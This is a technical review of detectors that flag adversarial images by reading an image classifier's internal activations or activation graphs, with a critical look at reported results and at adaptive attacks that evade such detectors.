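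*Detecting Adversarial Perturbations Through Spatial Behavior in Activation Spaces* (Katzir and Elovici, 2018) describes a detector that tracks how an image's apparent class changes from layer to layer. At each layer, the detector finds the five benign training images with the most similar activations and records their majority class. An altered image of a frog might produce the sequence frog, frog, truck, truck. The detector uses only benign images to estimate how likely each change of class between layers is, and it flags unlikely sequences. It had an AUC of 95% against the CW attack on CIFAR-10.

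### A separate model for each class

Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021), in *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test*, built a model for every unit and every class, again using only benign images. They used Fashion-MNIST, which contains 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothes, and read the units in the layer just before the output.

For each class, they divide a unit's activations into bins one standard deviation wide and count how many training images of the class fall in each bin. If $\hat{p}_{jc}(x)$ is the estimated probability of the bin that contains unit $j$'s activation on image $x$, the suspicion score is

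$$D_c(x) = -\sum_j \log \hat{p}_{jc}(x),$$

where $c$ is the predicted class. An activation in a bin with probability 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the score, and one in a bin with probability 0.001 adds about 6.9. Bins that were empty in training get a very low probability instead of zero, since a single zero would make the score infinite.

Merlo and colleagues chose histograms because the activations were far from normally distributed. The activations of ReLU units were highly skewed and included many zeros. A normal curve fitted to them would put much of its probability on negative values, which ReLU units never produce.

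They didn't test the model on small perturbations. They used images of random pixels, which were easy to separate from training images, and pictures of clothes rotated until the classifier made a mistake. The results for the rotated pictures varied widely by predicted class. Merlo and colleagues report them as Cliff's delta, a measure of overlap that converts directly to an AUC:

| Predicted class | AUC, rotated against training images | AUC, ordinary test against training images |
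|---|---|---|
| Trousers | 99.7% | 52% |
| Sneakers | 98% | 52% |
| Pullovers | 70% | 51% |
| Sandals | 63% | 57% |

The control in the last column shows that ordinary test pictures of sandals already look slightly more suspicious than training pictures, with an AUC of 57%, so the rotation accounts for only part of the 63%. A single threshold for all classes would work badly, because ordinary images of different classes have different average scores. The experiment shows that misclassified images can have quite normal activations for their predicted class, but it does not show how well the score would detect adversarial images made with a small perturbation budget.

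### Searching for the most unusual group of units

Adding up evidence from all units can hide an attack that disturbs only a few. Subset scanning addresses this by searching, for each image, for the group of units whose activations are jointly the most unusual. It needs only benign images for comparison.

The search starts by computing a p-value for each unit, which is the share of benign images that activate the unit at least as strongly as the new image does. For a benign image, the p-values should be spread roughly evenly between 0 and 1, so about 5% of them should be below 0.05. A group of units is suspicious if far more than 5% of its p-values are below 0.05.

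A common way to score a group is the Berk–Jones statistic. Take a cut-off $\alpha$, and suppose that $N_\alpha$ of the group's $N$ units have p-values of at most $\alpha$. If $N_\alpha/N$ is greater than $\alpha$, the score is

$$N\left[\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\log\frac{N_\alpha/N}{\alpha} + \left(1-\frac{N_\alpha}{N}\right)\log\frac{1-N_\alpha/N}{1-\alpha}\right],$$

and otherwise it is zero. The score grows with the size of the group and with the excess of small p-values. The search has to find the group and the cut-off that together give the highest score.

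With 512 units there are about $10^{154}$ possible groups, but almost none of them need to be checked. For any fixed cut-off, the best group contains every unit whose p-value is at or below it and no others. Leaving out one of these units shrinks the group without raising the share of its p-values at or below the cut-off, and adding any other unit lowers that share. For the best group, $N_\alpha = N$, and the score simplifies to $N_\alpha \log(1/\alpha)$.

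The detector therefore only has to sort the p-values and try each one as the cut-off. With six made-up units, the calculation looks like this:

| Units in the group | Largest p-value | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 × 4.61 = 4.6 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 2 × 3.91 = 7.8 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 3 × 3.51 = 10.5 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 4 × 1.61 = 6.4 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 5 × 0.69 = 3.5 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 6 × 0.11 = 0.6 |

The first three units form the most unusual group. The detector flags the image if this group's score is high compared with the top scores of benign images.

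That comparison is essential because the search finds a high-scoring group even in a benign image. Suppose a benign image has 512 evenly spread p-values. With no limit on the cut-off, its best group has about 188 units and a score of about 188. If an attack lowers the p-values of 40 units outside this group to 0.01, the top score rises only to about 233. The difference is much clearer if the cut-off can't exceed 0.05, as the benign image then scores about 77 and the attacked one about 208. Correlated units are a problem here too, since a benign image that raises many activations at once will also have a large group of small p-values.

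The p-value described above is low only for unusually strong responses. A unit that an attack silences gets a p-value near 1, so the search never adds it to the group. This loses evidence of the attack, because attacks also weaken the units that support the true class. A second search with the ranking reversed would cover these units.

Speakman and colleagues applied this search to a CIFAR-10 classifier in *Subset Scanning over Neural Network Activations* (2018). They reported that anomalous activations in shallow layers suppress the original image's activation pattern in deeper ones. If this is common, searching only for strong responses should miss part of the effect in deep layers.

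The later histogram version by Akumu and colleagues computes p-values up to four times faster than a search through stored activations. On an MNIST network, it kept about the same power to detect adversarial images, so the coarser bins seem to lose little information useful to the search.

### Choosing a few relevant units

Granda, Tuytelaars and Oramas (2020), in *Can the state of relevant neurons in a deep neural networks serve*, choose units by how well they predict the class. They first reduce each channel's grid to one number, the sum of its squared values, and rescale each layer so that wide layers don't dominate. Then they solve

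$$\min_W \|X^\top W - L^\top\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|w_c\|_1 \leq \mu \text{ for every class } c.$$

Each column of $X$ contains the unit responses to one image, and the matching column of $L$ has a 1 for the image's class and 0 for the others. The weights $w_c$ combine the responses into a prediction for class $c$. Because the absolute weights can sum to at most $\mu$, most are zero, and the units with nonzero weights count as relevant.

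Granda and colleagues do this once with benign images of a class and once with adversarial images that the classifier assigns to it. They keep the units that are relevant in both cases and train a random forest of 1,000 trees on their activations. The forest also gets the predicted class indirectly, because the detector zeroes the values of all units that belong to other classes.

They measured accuracy on equal numbers of benign and adversarial images, so random guessing would be 50% accurate. The next table is for a CIFAR-10 network with 3,272 units. The detector used fewer than 2% of them.

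| Attack | With the predicted class | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 95.4% | 86.4% |
| JSMA | 92.6% | 86.4% |
| CW | 87.9% | 72.1% |

This is direct evidence that a detector should compare an image with benign images of its predicted class. The exact choice of relevant units had a smaller effect. Using the predicted class and units that were relevant for only one kind of image, benign or adversarial, the detector scored 91.5%, 92.6% and 87.3%. Granda and colleagues didn't run the detector on randomly chosen units, so it's unclear how much the selection contributes.

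They also measured how far each image's activations were from the average activations of a class's benign images. Images that JSMA had pushed into a class were closer to that average than images of other classes were, but typically farther from it than the class's own benign images. In the earlier example of a frog altered to look like a truck, this result is closer to version A, where some trace of the frog remains, than to version B.

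In a separate test with stronger attack settings, the detector caught 94% of FGSM images, 95% of JSMA images and 82% of CW images at best. NIC's published figures for these attacks are 100%, 94% and 96%. Granda and colleagues can fairly call their method much lighter, since NIC reads every unit, but their detector flagged around 14% of benign images in the CW test. It also needs adversarial images for training, and they tested it on stronger versions of familiar attacks but not on new kinds of attack.

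### Neural Fingerprints

Fisher, Shahar and Resheff (2024), in *Neural Fingerprints for Adversarial Attack Detection*, detect adversarial images with fingerprints, each the plain average of 50 activations from the last layers of the network. For each class, they try 100,000 random groups of units and keep the 20 whose averages best separate benign images of that class from images of other classes that an attacker has altered so the network misclassifies them as that class.

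The measure is Cohen's d, the difference between the two means divided by their typical standard deviation. A group scores well only if its units tend to move in the same direction, because rises and falls cancel in an average. Fisher and colleagues model each fingerprint with two normal distributions, one for benign images and one for attacked ones. A normal distribution is more reasonable for these fingerprints than for the single units of Merlo and colleagues, because the average response of 50 units is usually much less skewed than the response of one.

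The detector then combines the 20 fingerprints in one of three ways. It can add up their log likelihood ratios, count how many favour "attacked", or ignore the attacked model and flag images that are improbable under the benign one. These are the detection rates on ImageNet at a 1% false-positive rate, for a convolutional network (Inception V3) and a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches:

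| Network and attack | Likelihood ratio | Vote | Benign model only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3, repeated FGSM | 98.7% | 98.2% | 94.0% |
| Inception V3, PGD | 98.6% | 97.9% | 97.4% |
| Vision transformer, repeated FGSM | 96.9% | 97.4% | 93.6% |
| Vision transformer, PGD | 96.5% | 96.8% | 95.0% |

Twenty mediocre fingerprints can be enough when combined. A fingerprint with a Cohen's d of 1 has an AUC of only 76%. If 20 of them were independent, their sum would have a d of $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$, enough to catch 98% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. With a correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the sum would catch only about 62%. So either the fingerprints are nearly independent or the best 20 of 100,000 have a d well above 1. Fisher and colleagues don't report the correlations.

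The comparison itself is unusually fair, because the benign and attacked images share the same predicted class. The attacks weren't extreme either. They used a budget of 0.01 and stopped once the classifier was 70% confident in the wrong class, usually after 3 to 10 steps for repeated FGSM. But there are several reasons to expect worse results in practice:

- Fisher and colleagues used only benign images on which the classifier was at least 50% confident in the correct class. Harder images would probably cause more false alarms.
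- They describe the images as ImageNet validation data, but that set has only 50 images per class and they used 500. Most of the images probably came from the classifier's own training set, where benign activations may be more regular than on new photographs.
- The two attacks are close relatives, and the detector trained on the same attack that it faced in each test. RAID also transferred perfectly among attacks of this type while failing on others.

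The version with only a benign model should be less tied to one attack. Fisher and colleagues say this version can't filter fingerprints by how well they separate attacked images from benign ones. Yet they report 20 fingerprints for all three versions, so it isn't clear how they chose the 20 for this one. NIC's value models, trained without any adversarial images, had also caught 99–100% of similar attacks on ImageNet at a false-positive rate of 1.4%.

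### How much the strength of a response adds

In theory, how much a detector gains by reading activation values instead of counting firing units depends on the firing threshold. In the earlier example, 100 independent units have an average activation that rises from 1.0 to 1.2 under attack, with a standard deviation of 1.0. A detector can add up the activations or count how many units fire.

| What the detector adds up | AUC |
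|---|---|
| Activation values | 92% |
| Firing, with the threshold at 1.1 | 87% |
| Firing, with a threshold that 5% of benign activations exceed | 76% |

Thresholding the responses loses fairly little of the signal here if the threshold is well placed, but most of it if the threshold is badly placed. Response values would have a larger advantage if attacks mainly made active units respond more strongly, and no advantage if attacks only switched units between two fixed levels.

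None of these studies measures the difference directly by giving the same detector firing bits and then activation values from the same units. NIC comes closest in spirit, since Ma and colleagues define provenance as which active units in one layer lead to which active units in the next, but they test a pair of class predictions that extra classifiers compute from activation values. The 2025 comparison by Zhao and colleagues had mixed results and changed the classification method along with the input. Most newer detectors, including one from 2026 that applies logistic regression to activations, use activation values with no test of whether firing bits alone would be enough. The comparison would be easy to run on RAID, because replacing its 64 activations with 64 firing bits and retraining the forest would leave everything else unchanged.

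## Detectors that add the connections between units

Activation frequency and average activation describe one unit at a time, so they can miss a change in how units fire together. Here is a made-up example with two units, A and B, which output 1 if they fire and 0 if they don't.

| | Both fire | Only A fires | Only B fires | Neither fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign images | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
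| Adversarial images | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Units A and B each fire on half of the benign images and half of the adversarial ones, so neither unit's firing frequency nor its average activation differs between the sets. Each unit's likelihood ratio is therefore always 1. The number of units that fire is 0 or 2 on benign images and 1 on adversarial ones, so using it as a score gives an AUC of 50%. But a detector that checks whether A and B agree classifies every image correctly.

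Any model that can combine activations could learn this rule without a graph, including the alarm model in Dense-Layer Analysis. The hard part is finding the pair. RAID would probably discard both units, because it keeps those whose averages change most. A layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and with a thousand or so training images, many pairs will look informative by chance. The classifier's connections can narrow the search to pairs that feed the same unit in the next layer, since the classifier itself combines those.

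The change may already be visible in the next layer, though. If a unit C outputs $\text{ReLU}(A + B - 1)$, it fires on half of the benign images and on none of the adversarial ones, so a detector can catch the attack from C's activation alone. Adding connections should therefore help most when no single later unit's activation distinguishes adversarial images from benign ones.

### How NeuroTrace builds and reads a graph

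NeuroTrace, the 2026 detector from Ben Hmida and Khan, uses the inference provenance graphs that DeepProv introduced. It works as follows:

1. Hooks, which are small pieces of code attached to the classifier's layers, copy out the activations as the classifier processes an image. For each unit, NeuroTrace keeps the mean, L2 norm and sparsity ratio.
2. A threshold filters out units that respond weakly.
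3. NeuroTrace connects each unit to the units that it feeds in the next layer and labels the connection with the classifier's weight. For convolutions, it combines the filter weights between two channels into one value. Connections through steps without weights, such as pooling, get the value 1.
4. A graph neural network updates each unit's numbers using those of its neighbours. It does this three times, so information can travel up to three connections.
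5. The network averages the results over all units and outputs a probability that the image is adversarial.

In the example above, suppose C's neighbours are A and B. After one update, C can hold their average, which is 0 or 1 on benign images and 0.5 on adversarial ones. The network can easily learn to separate 0.5 from the other two values.

But this works only if a silent unit stays in the graph with a value of zero. If the threshold removes silent units, the average over the remaining neighbours is 1 whether one or both of the original two fire. Ben Hmida and Khan say in one place that they leave weak units out, and in another that each unit stores a yes-or-no mark for whether it passed the threshold. Their CIFAR-10 graphs have 2,330 units on average for each of FGSM, PGD and Square, which suggests the weak units stay in.

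### Results on CIFAR-10

The image classifier is a ResNet-20, a small network in the same family as ResNet-18. For each of six attacks, Ben Hmida and Khan trained a detector on 800 benign and 800 adversarial graphs and tested it on 200 of each. They also trained one detector on a mixture of all six attacks. The false-positive rates in the table are calculated from the precision and recall they report.

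| Attack | AUC | FPR at the usual threshold | TPR at 1% FPR | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 4.0% | 91.0% | 96.75% | 99.75% |
| PGD | 99.6% | 4.0% | 90.5% | 97.75% | 99.75% |
| APGD-DLR | 99.7% | 4.0% | 89.0% | 97.50% | 99.75% |
| Square | 99.9% | 3.5% | 98.0% | 98.00% | 99.75% |
| SPSA | 99.9% | 2.0% | 97.0% | 98.50% | 100% |
| SIT | 99.98% | 2.0% | 99.0% | 99.00% | 100% |

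These are very good results, although the detectors trained on a single white-box attack still miss about one image in ten at a 1% false-positive rate. The detector trained on the mixture does better on every attack, perhaps because it had more training data. Ben Hmida and Khan rightly point out that this isn't a test on unseen attacks.

They trained the detector on the three white-box attacks (FGSM, PGD and APGD-DLR) and tested it on the three black-box ones, then did the reverse. Accuracy was between 96.7% and 100%, and the AUC was at least 99.8%. They consider this their strongest evidence that different attacks disturb the classifier in similar ways.

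This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because white-box and black-box attackers find their changes to the image in different ways, but the changes may look similar.

All six attacks limit the L-infinity distance, with the same very large maximum budget. RAID also transferred well among attacks of this type, but it failed on attacks that limit other distances. Ben Hmida and Khan didn't test NeuroTrace against CW, DeepFool or JSMA, or against an attacker who knows about the detector.

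### How much the numbers can support

A 1% false-positive rate on 200 benign test images means two false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The detector trained on the mixture raised no false alarms on 200 images, but its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

The transfer test seems to be much smaller. Ben Hmida and Khan don't give its size, but the percentages fit 30 benign and 30 adversarial images per attack:

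- The lowest detection rate is 93.33%, or 28 out of 30.
- Several precisions are 96.77%, or 30 correct alarms out of 31.
- Several AUCs are 99.89%, which is exactly what one wrongly ordered pair out of 30 × 30 = 900 gives.

A multiple of 30 would also fit, but only if every count were multiplied by the same factor. With 30 benign images, a single false alarm is a rate of 3.3%, so the reported TPR at 1% FPR is the TPR with no false alarms. Zero false alarms in 30 images is compatible with a true FPR of nearly 10%.

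The test images may also have overlapped with the validation images. The paper describes training, validation and test sets, but the graphs that Ben Hmida and Khan released with their code come only in training and validation folders. If they used the same images to choose the best version of the detector and to test it, the results are somewhat optimistic.

Ben Hmida and Khan give the time to extract a ResNet-20 graph as 15–25 milliseconds in the text but 16–21 seconds in the table of measurements, about a thousand times longer. The longer time is probably right, since the discussion also mentions tens of seconds per graph. Each graph takes up 0.5–2 MB according to the text and 5.3 MB, about 1,700 times the size of the image, according to the table. At 18 seconds each, the 2,000 graphs for one attack would take ten hours, which might explain why the transfer test is so small. Ben Hmida and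 Khan recommend the method mainly for offline uses, such as investigating an incident.

### Whether the graph helps

NeuroTrace's high scores don't show that connections are useful, because the detector also gets three statistics for every unit. Ben Hmida and Khan list separating the effects of the two as future work. There are a few reasons to suspect that the unit statistics account for most of the detector's performance.

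The classifier's weights are the same for every image, so the graph adds no information about an image beyond the unit statistics and which units passed the threshold. The graph can only make useful combinations of units easier for the detector to learn.

The connection weights may not affect the detector's decision. In the update rule that Ben Hmida and Khan give, a unit's new value depends on which neighbours it has, but not on the weights of the connections to them. The code may differ from this description. The saved models are labelled "hgt", which probably stands for heterogeneous graph transformer, while the paper describes a simpler network called GraphSAGE.

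The pattern of connections also seems to vary little. The average graph has 108,909 connections for FGSM, 108,755 for PGD and 108,737 for Square, a spread of less than 0.2%. (Equal counts could still hide differences in which connections are present, and the paper doesn't give separate counts for benign images.)

At the same maximum perturbation budget of 0.3, RAID detected every FGSM and PGD image on CIFAR-10 with no false alarms, using only 64 activations. The classifier was different, but evidently a detector can do extremely well against such large perturbations without a graph.

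A simple, direct way to test whether the real connections help would be to train the same detector on graphs with randomly rewired connections, keeping the unit statistics and the number of connections per unit unchanged. If accuracy didn't fall, the real connections wouldn't be improving detection.

### Connections that change with the image

Other graph detectors give each connection a number that depends on the image. In *Adversary Detection in Neural Networks via Persistent Homology*, Gebhart and Schrater (2017) compute this number by multiplying a unit's activation by the connection's weight. They then add the connections to an empty graph one at a time, from strongest to weakest, and record when groups of connected units appear and merge.

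Suppose the connection A–B has strength 5, C–D has strength 3 and B–C has strength 1. If we add the connections from strongest to weakest, the group A–B appears at 5 and C–D at 3, and they merge at 1. The C–D group therefore lasts from 3 to 1. A list of such lifetimes summarises the graph but leaves out which units are in each group, so two quite different graphs can have the same list.

The detector reached 98% accuracy on MNIST against CW. One of Gebhart and Schrater's examples is a "1" altered so that the classifier labels it a "7". The summary of this altered image looks more like that of the original "1" than that of a "7" altered to be labeled a "1". At least on MNIST, the classifier's internal computation seems to keep some trace of the original image, as in version A of the frog example.

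The effective-path method of Qiu and colleagues also follows activations multiplied by weights. Their detector traces one path for the predicted class and another for the runner-up. If an attacker turns a frog into a truck, the runner-up is often still "frog", so its path looks more like a normal path for its class than a runner-up's path usually does. On two ImageNet networks, the combined score had AUCs of 82–89% against five untargeted attacks. Tracing the full path through ResNet-50 took 68 seconds per image, but tracing only part of the network took 0.8 seconds. On AlexNet, tracing only the last three layers gave nearly the same accuracy as tracing all of them.

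### CIGA

CIGA, a 2024 detector from Fei Zhang and colleagues, keeps only the units that matter for the prediction. As Ben Hmida and colleagues describe it, CIGA scores units with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network and divides it among the units that produced it. CIGA then trains one-class models on the graphs that result from benign images.

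This could discard useful evidence, since CIGA would drop any unit that an attack disturbs only as a side effect. NeuroTrace keeps such units, and in Ben Hmida and Khan's comparison it has the higher detection rate on every attack:

| Attack | CIGA | NeuroTrace |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.49% | 99.75% |
| PGD | 90.09% | 99.75% |
| APGD | 90.01% | 99.75% |
| SPSA | 93.56% | 98.89% |
| SIT | 95.62% | 98.33% |
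| Square | 94.16% | 98.61% |

The comparison is unfair because NeuroTrace's first three figures are identical to its accuracies after training on all six attacks, while CIGA's one-class models learn from benign images alone. NeuroTrace's SIT figure matches the transfer test, and its SPSA and Square figures match neither set of results. When trained only on FGSM, NeuroTrace had an accuracy of 96.75% on FGSM, below CIGA's figure. The comparison also lacks false-positive rates.

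### Ranking connections by relevance

Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection*, apply the same relevance method to connections. If unit $k$ has relevance $R_k$, the share that flows back to unit $i$ in the previous layer is

$$R_{ik} = R_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ik}^{+}}{\sum_h z_{hk}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ik}^{-}}{\sum_h z_{hk}^{-}}\right),$$

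where $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Here $z_{ik}^{+}$ is unit $i$'s activation times its weight to $k$ if that weight is positive, and zero otherwise, while $z_{ik}^{-}$ is the same product for negative weights. (A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero.) With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, suppose $k$ has a relevance of 1 and its three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −1. Their connections get relevances of 2 × 3/4 = 1.5, 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 and −1, which add up to 1 again.

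The detector ranks all connections by relevance and keeps the top 1%. It then calculates each unit's degree, defined here as the number of outgoing connections kept minus the number of incoming connections kept. The ranking would stay the same if every activation were five times as large, so the detector should be insensitive to overall strength, as a binary firing code is.

To score an image, the detector compares the degrees of the image's units with those of stored benign and adversarial images that have the same predicted class. Suppose a unit has degree 5 on the new image, degrees 5, 6 and 7 on three benign images, and degrees 1, 2 and 3 on three adversarial ones. The average difference is 1 from the benign images and 3 from the adversarial ones. The detector adds up these differences over selected units and divides the benign total by the adversarial total. For this unit alone, the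 ratio is 1/3, which suggests that the image is benign.

It selects units whose average degree is lower under attack, either in every class at once or separately for each class. The next table has the AUCs for the two hardest attacks on CIFAR-10. RSA is a baseline that doesn't use a graph. It randomly compresses one layer's activations and compares them with class averages.

| Network and attack | Same units for every class | Units selected for each class | RSA |
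|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, CW | 80% | 98% | 85% |
| MobileNet, DeepFool | 74% | 92% | 49% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, CW | 81% | 96% | 99% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, DeepFool | 64% | 89% | 99% |
| VGG19, CW | 75% | 97% | 72% |
| VGG19, DeepFool | 99% | 99% | 74% |

Selecting units for each class helps a lot, which fits the earlier evidence that a detector should take the predicted class into account. This version had AUCs of at least 94% against FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack. The test sets are much larger than NeuroTrace's, with about 6,000 images for each combination of network and attack.

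Nwaigwe and colleagues write that both versions outperform RSA, but on Inception-ResNet-v2, RSA beats both on CW, DeepFool and Square. Activations from a single layer can therefore be more informative than this graph, at least for some networks. For the three large networks, the graph covers only the last few fully connected layers, which keeps the running time reasonable but leaves out the convolutional layers.

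The choice of model applied to the graph also matters. With VGG19 and CW, a logistic regression on the same degrees caught 4% of adversarial images while accepting 99.8% of benign ones. With two other summaries of the graph, it caught less than 1%. A detection rate at one threshold isn't directly comparable to the 97% AUC, but the gap is so large that the logistic regression must be missing most of the signal or using a very bad threshold.

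### Moving a detector to a new classifier

A detector that uses a classifier's internal activations normally stops working when the classifier is replaced, because the new classifier has different units. GraphRectify, from Vashagh and Razavi-Far, is intended to transfer the detector to the new classifier.

Its graph has four nodes, one for each main stage of the classifier. Each node is a list of 128 numbers that a small trained layer computes from the stage's channel averages. The connections are cosine similarities between the nodes, with negative values set to zero. Unlike the classifier's weights, they change with every image. A two-layer graph neural network takes the nodes and similarities as input and classifies the image as adversarial or not.

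To move to a new classifier, GraphRectify freezes this graph network and trains new layers to compute the nodes. It also runs the old classifier on the same image and uses its nodes to correct the new ones, changing each number by at most 0.1. Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested three such moves, including one from ResNet-18 to MobileNetV2, which has a different design. All the attacks used a budget of 8/255 and targeted both the classifier and the detector. The table gives the average AUCs.

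| Images | GraphRectify | New detector trained from scratch | Old detector reused unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 89.7% | 33.6% |
| SVHN | 93.8% | 81.9% | 16.1% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 80.3% | 40.0% |
| All three | 87.7% | 84.0% | 29.9% |

Almost all of the average gain comes from SVHN. On the other two datasets together, GraphRectify does about as well as a detector trained from scratch. It also needs a reasonable amount of data. With only 1% of the training images for the new classifier, its AUC was 76.4%, compared with 78.9% for training from scratch.

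I think the AUCs far below 50% in the last column probably have a simpler explanation than Vashagh and Razavi-Far's, which is roughly that the old detector's scores reversed their meaning.

An attacker who lowers the suspicion score that an uninformative detector gives adversarial images will make them look less suspicious than benign ones, so the AUC will fall below 50%. Reversing the score wouldn't fix this, because the attacker would raise the original score instead.

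Without the old classifier's nodes, GraphRectify's AUC drops to 81.9%, lower than a new detector's. But these nodes might also make the attacks weaker. During training, GraphRectify blocks gradients through the old classifier, and the paper doesn't say whether the attacks restore them. If they don't, the attacker ignores part of how the image affects the detector, which would favour only the full version of GraphRectify.

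Using the old classifier also means running two classifiers on every image. As with NeuroTrace, it's unclear what the graph contributes, because all five versions that Vashagh and Razavi-Far compared use the same kind of graph network.

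## Tests against attackers who know the detector

GraphRectify's tests were unusual because the attacker tried to evade the detector as well as fool the classifier. Most of the detection rates so far come from fixed attacks, so they are weak evidence of how well a detector would work against an attacker who has a copy of it.

### Why unit statistics are exposed

The classifier computes activations from the image's pixels, and the detector computes its score from those activations. An attacker with a copy of both can therefore work out how each pixel affects the score, just as they can for the label, and search for an image that the classifier mislabels but the detector gives an ordinary score.

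A rough calculation suggests that such images should often exist. For a small change $\delta$ to the image, the wrong class's lead over the true class changes by about $g \cdot \delta$ and the suspicion score by about $s \cdot \delta$, where $g$ and $s$ are the two gradients. Suppose the attacker limits the L2 size of $\delta$ and allows only changes that leave the score alone. If $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients, the largest possible gain in the lead is

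$$\|g\|\,\|\delta\|\,\sin\theta,$$

compared with $\|g\|\,\|\delta\|$ when there is no detector. If the cosine of the angle is 0.5, the attacker keeps 87% of the gain. If it is 0.9, the attacker keeps 44% and needs about 2.3 times the budget. So the detector is expensive to evade only if the two gradients are nearly parallel.

Attackers are usually allowed to change an image more than they need to fool the classifier. Carlini and Wagner fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier with an average L2 change of 0.169, while the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value allows an L2 change of up to 1.74.

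Reading more units gives a detector only limited extra protection. If it checks 50 separate statistics, an attacker must control all 50, but can adjust 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image to do so.

This argument treats the network as linear, which is accurate only for small changes. An attacker also can't keep every statistic unchanged, because the label depends on the activations. In ResNet-18, for example, the 512 final averages have to change, and the attacker needs them to reach values that are ordinary for the new class, as in version B of the frog example. Tests are needed to find out whether an image within the budget can do this.

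### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner took ten detectors from seven papers and designed an attack against each. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple image collections. Six had already done much worse than their designers expected against a strong attack that was not designed to evade the detector.

Three of the ten read hidden layers:

| Detector | What it reads | CW attack that ignores the detector | Attack that targets the detector |
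|---|---|---|---|
| Metzen's network | Convolutional layers | CIFAR-10: 81% TPR at 28% FPR | Evades it on CIFAR-10; average L2 change rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| Li's cascade | Convolutional layers, compressed | CIFAR-10: 56% TPR at 40% FPR (first stage) | Not needed |
| Feinman's density estimate | Last hidden layer | Works on MNIST, fails on CIFAR-10 | Evades it on MNIST; average L2 change rises from 2.05 to 3.81 |

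Metzen's network, which Lu and colleagues compared with SafetyNet, had caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. An attacker who targeted it needed changes about a third larger, but they were still too small to see. Li's cascade flags an image if any stage flags it, so the stages' false alarms add up. Carlini and Wagner's version flagged 98% of benign CIFAR-10 images.

Feinman's detector, the most informative of the three, measures how similar an image's final hidden activations are to those of training images with the same predicted class. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images scored as more typical of their new predicted class than the original images did of theirs, though the attack wasn't designed to do this. So for that layer and that score, a fixed attack often produced something like version B.

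On MNIST, the detector forced attackers to make larger changes, averaging 3.81, a size people can begin to notice. Keeping the detector's data secret didn't help much. An attacker who built a density estimate from a separate 5% of the training data succeeded with changes of the same size.

Carlini and Wagner also found that a badly designed attack can make a detector look robust. Another of Feinman's detectors switches units off at random and checks whether the prediction varies. The detector still caught 60% of adversarial images from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, because the two parts of the attack's objective were on very different scales. They then defeated the detector with a better objective.

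### SafetyNet without useful gradients

SafetyNet reduces activations to a few levels, which removes most of the gradient an attacker would follow. *Stochastic Substitute Training* (Hashemi, Cusack and Keller, 2018) tested whether this is enough to stop an attack. Lu and colleagues hadn't published SafetyNet's code, so Hashemi and colleagues rebuilt the detector on an MNIST network, using four levels and the rule that rejects low-confidence images. The rebuilt detector was 95% accurate.

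The attacker didn't have the parameters of the classifier or the detector and didn't know which layer the detector used. The attacker could only submit images and see the classifier's logits and the detector's output. These outputs were used to train ordinary, smooth networks to imitate the classifier and the detector, and the attack was then run on the imitations. The imitation detector took pixels directly as input.

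The resulting images fooled the classifier, passed the confidence rule and evaded the detector for 98 of 100 test digits. The average L2 change was 3.37, not far below the 3.81 at which Carlini and Wagner thought changes became noticeable.

This is a small test on the easiest image collection, and the rebuilt detector may differ from the original in important ways, such as its thresholds. It is still good evidence that the lack of a useful gradient does not make discrete codes secure. Another network can learn a smooth approximation of the mapping from image to code from examples.

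### Why many adaptive tests are too weak

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends testing a defence with many attacks and counting the defence as failing on an image if any attack succeeds. The resulting success rate can be much higher than the average across attacks. If two attacks each succeed on half of the images but never on the same ones, the average is 50%, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on every image.

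By 2020 almost every new defence came with some adaptive test. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and got around all of them, at least in part, without new techniques. The original tests had mostly failed to break the defences because they reused an attack designed for another defence or used an objective that didn't match what the attacker needed.

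One of the thirteen defenses, by Roth and colleagues, resembles unit-based detectors. It compares an image's logits before and after adding random noise, on the theory that noise partly undoes an adversarial change. Roth and colleagues reported a 71.4% detection rate on one CIFAR-10 network for perturbations of up to 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues noticed that two standard attacks are easy to catch, PGD because it makes the classifier abnormally confident in the wrong class, and CW because it stops so close to the boundary between classes that a little noise changes the label. An attacker can avoid both signs by aiming for the logits of a real image from another class. This cut detection to 17%, or to 10% for a version that used ten kinds of noise. Including the noise in the attack's objective cut detection to 0%, and the classifier was wrong every time.

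Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019) had independently reached much the same result in *Are Odds Really Odd?* They then tried to repair the detector by replacing its statistical test with a small neural network that takes the same clean and noisy logits as input. The table gives true-positive rates at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Attack | TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Small network | Imitates the average logits of benign images | 1.6% or less |
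| Same network, retrained on such images | Same attack | 62.7% |
| Same network, retrained on such images | Targets the retrained network | 1.7% |
| Network retrained repeatedly against the attacker | Targets the final network | 2.9% |

A detector that flagged images at random would catch 5%. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the logits of benign and adversarial images aren't fundamentally different. The result covers only one classifier, trained in the ordinary way, but it suggests that the problem for that classifier lies in the logits themselves. If an attacker can give them ordinary values, a better-trained detector that uses only logits can't help.

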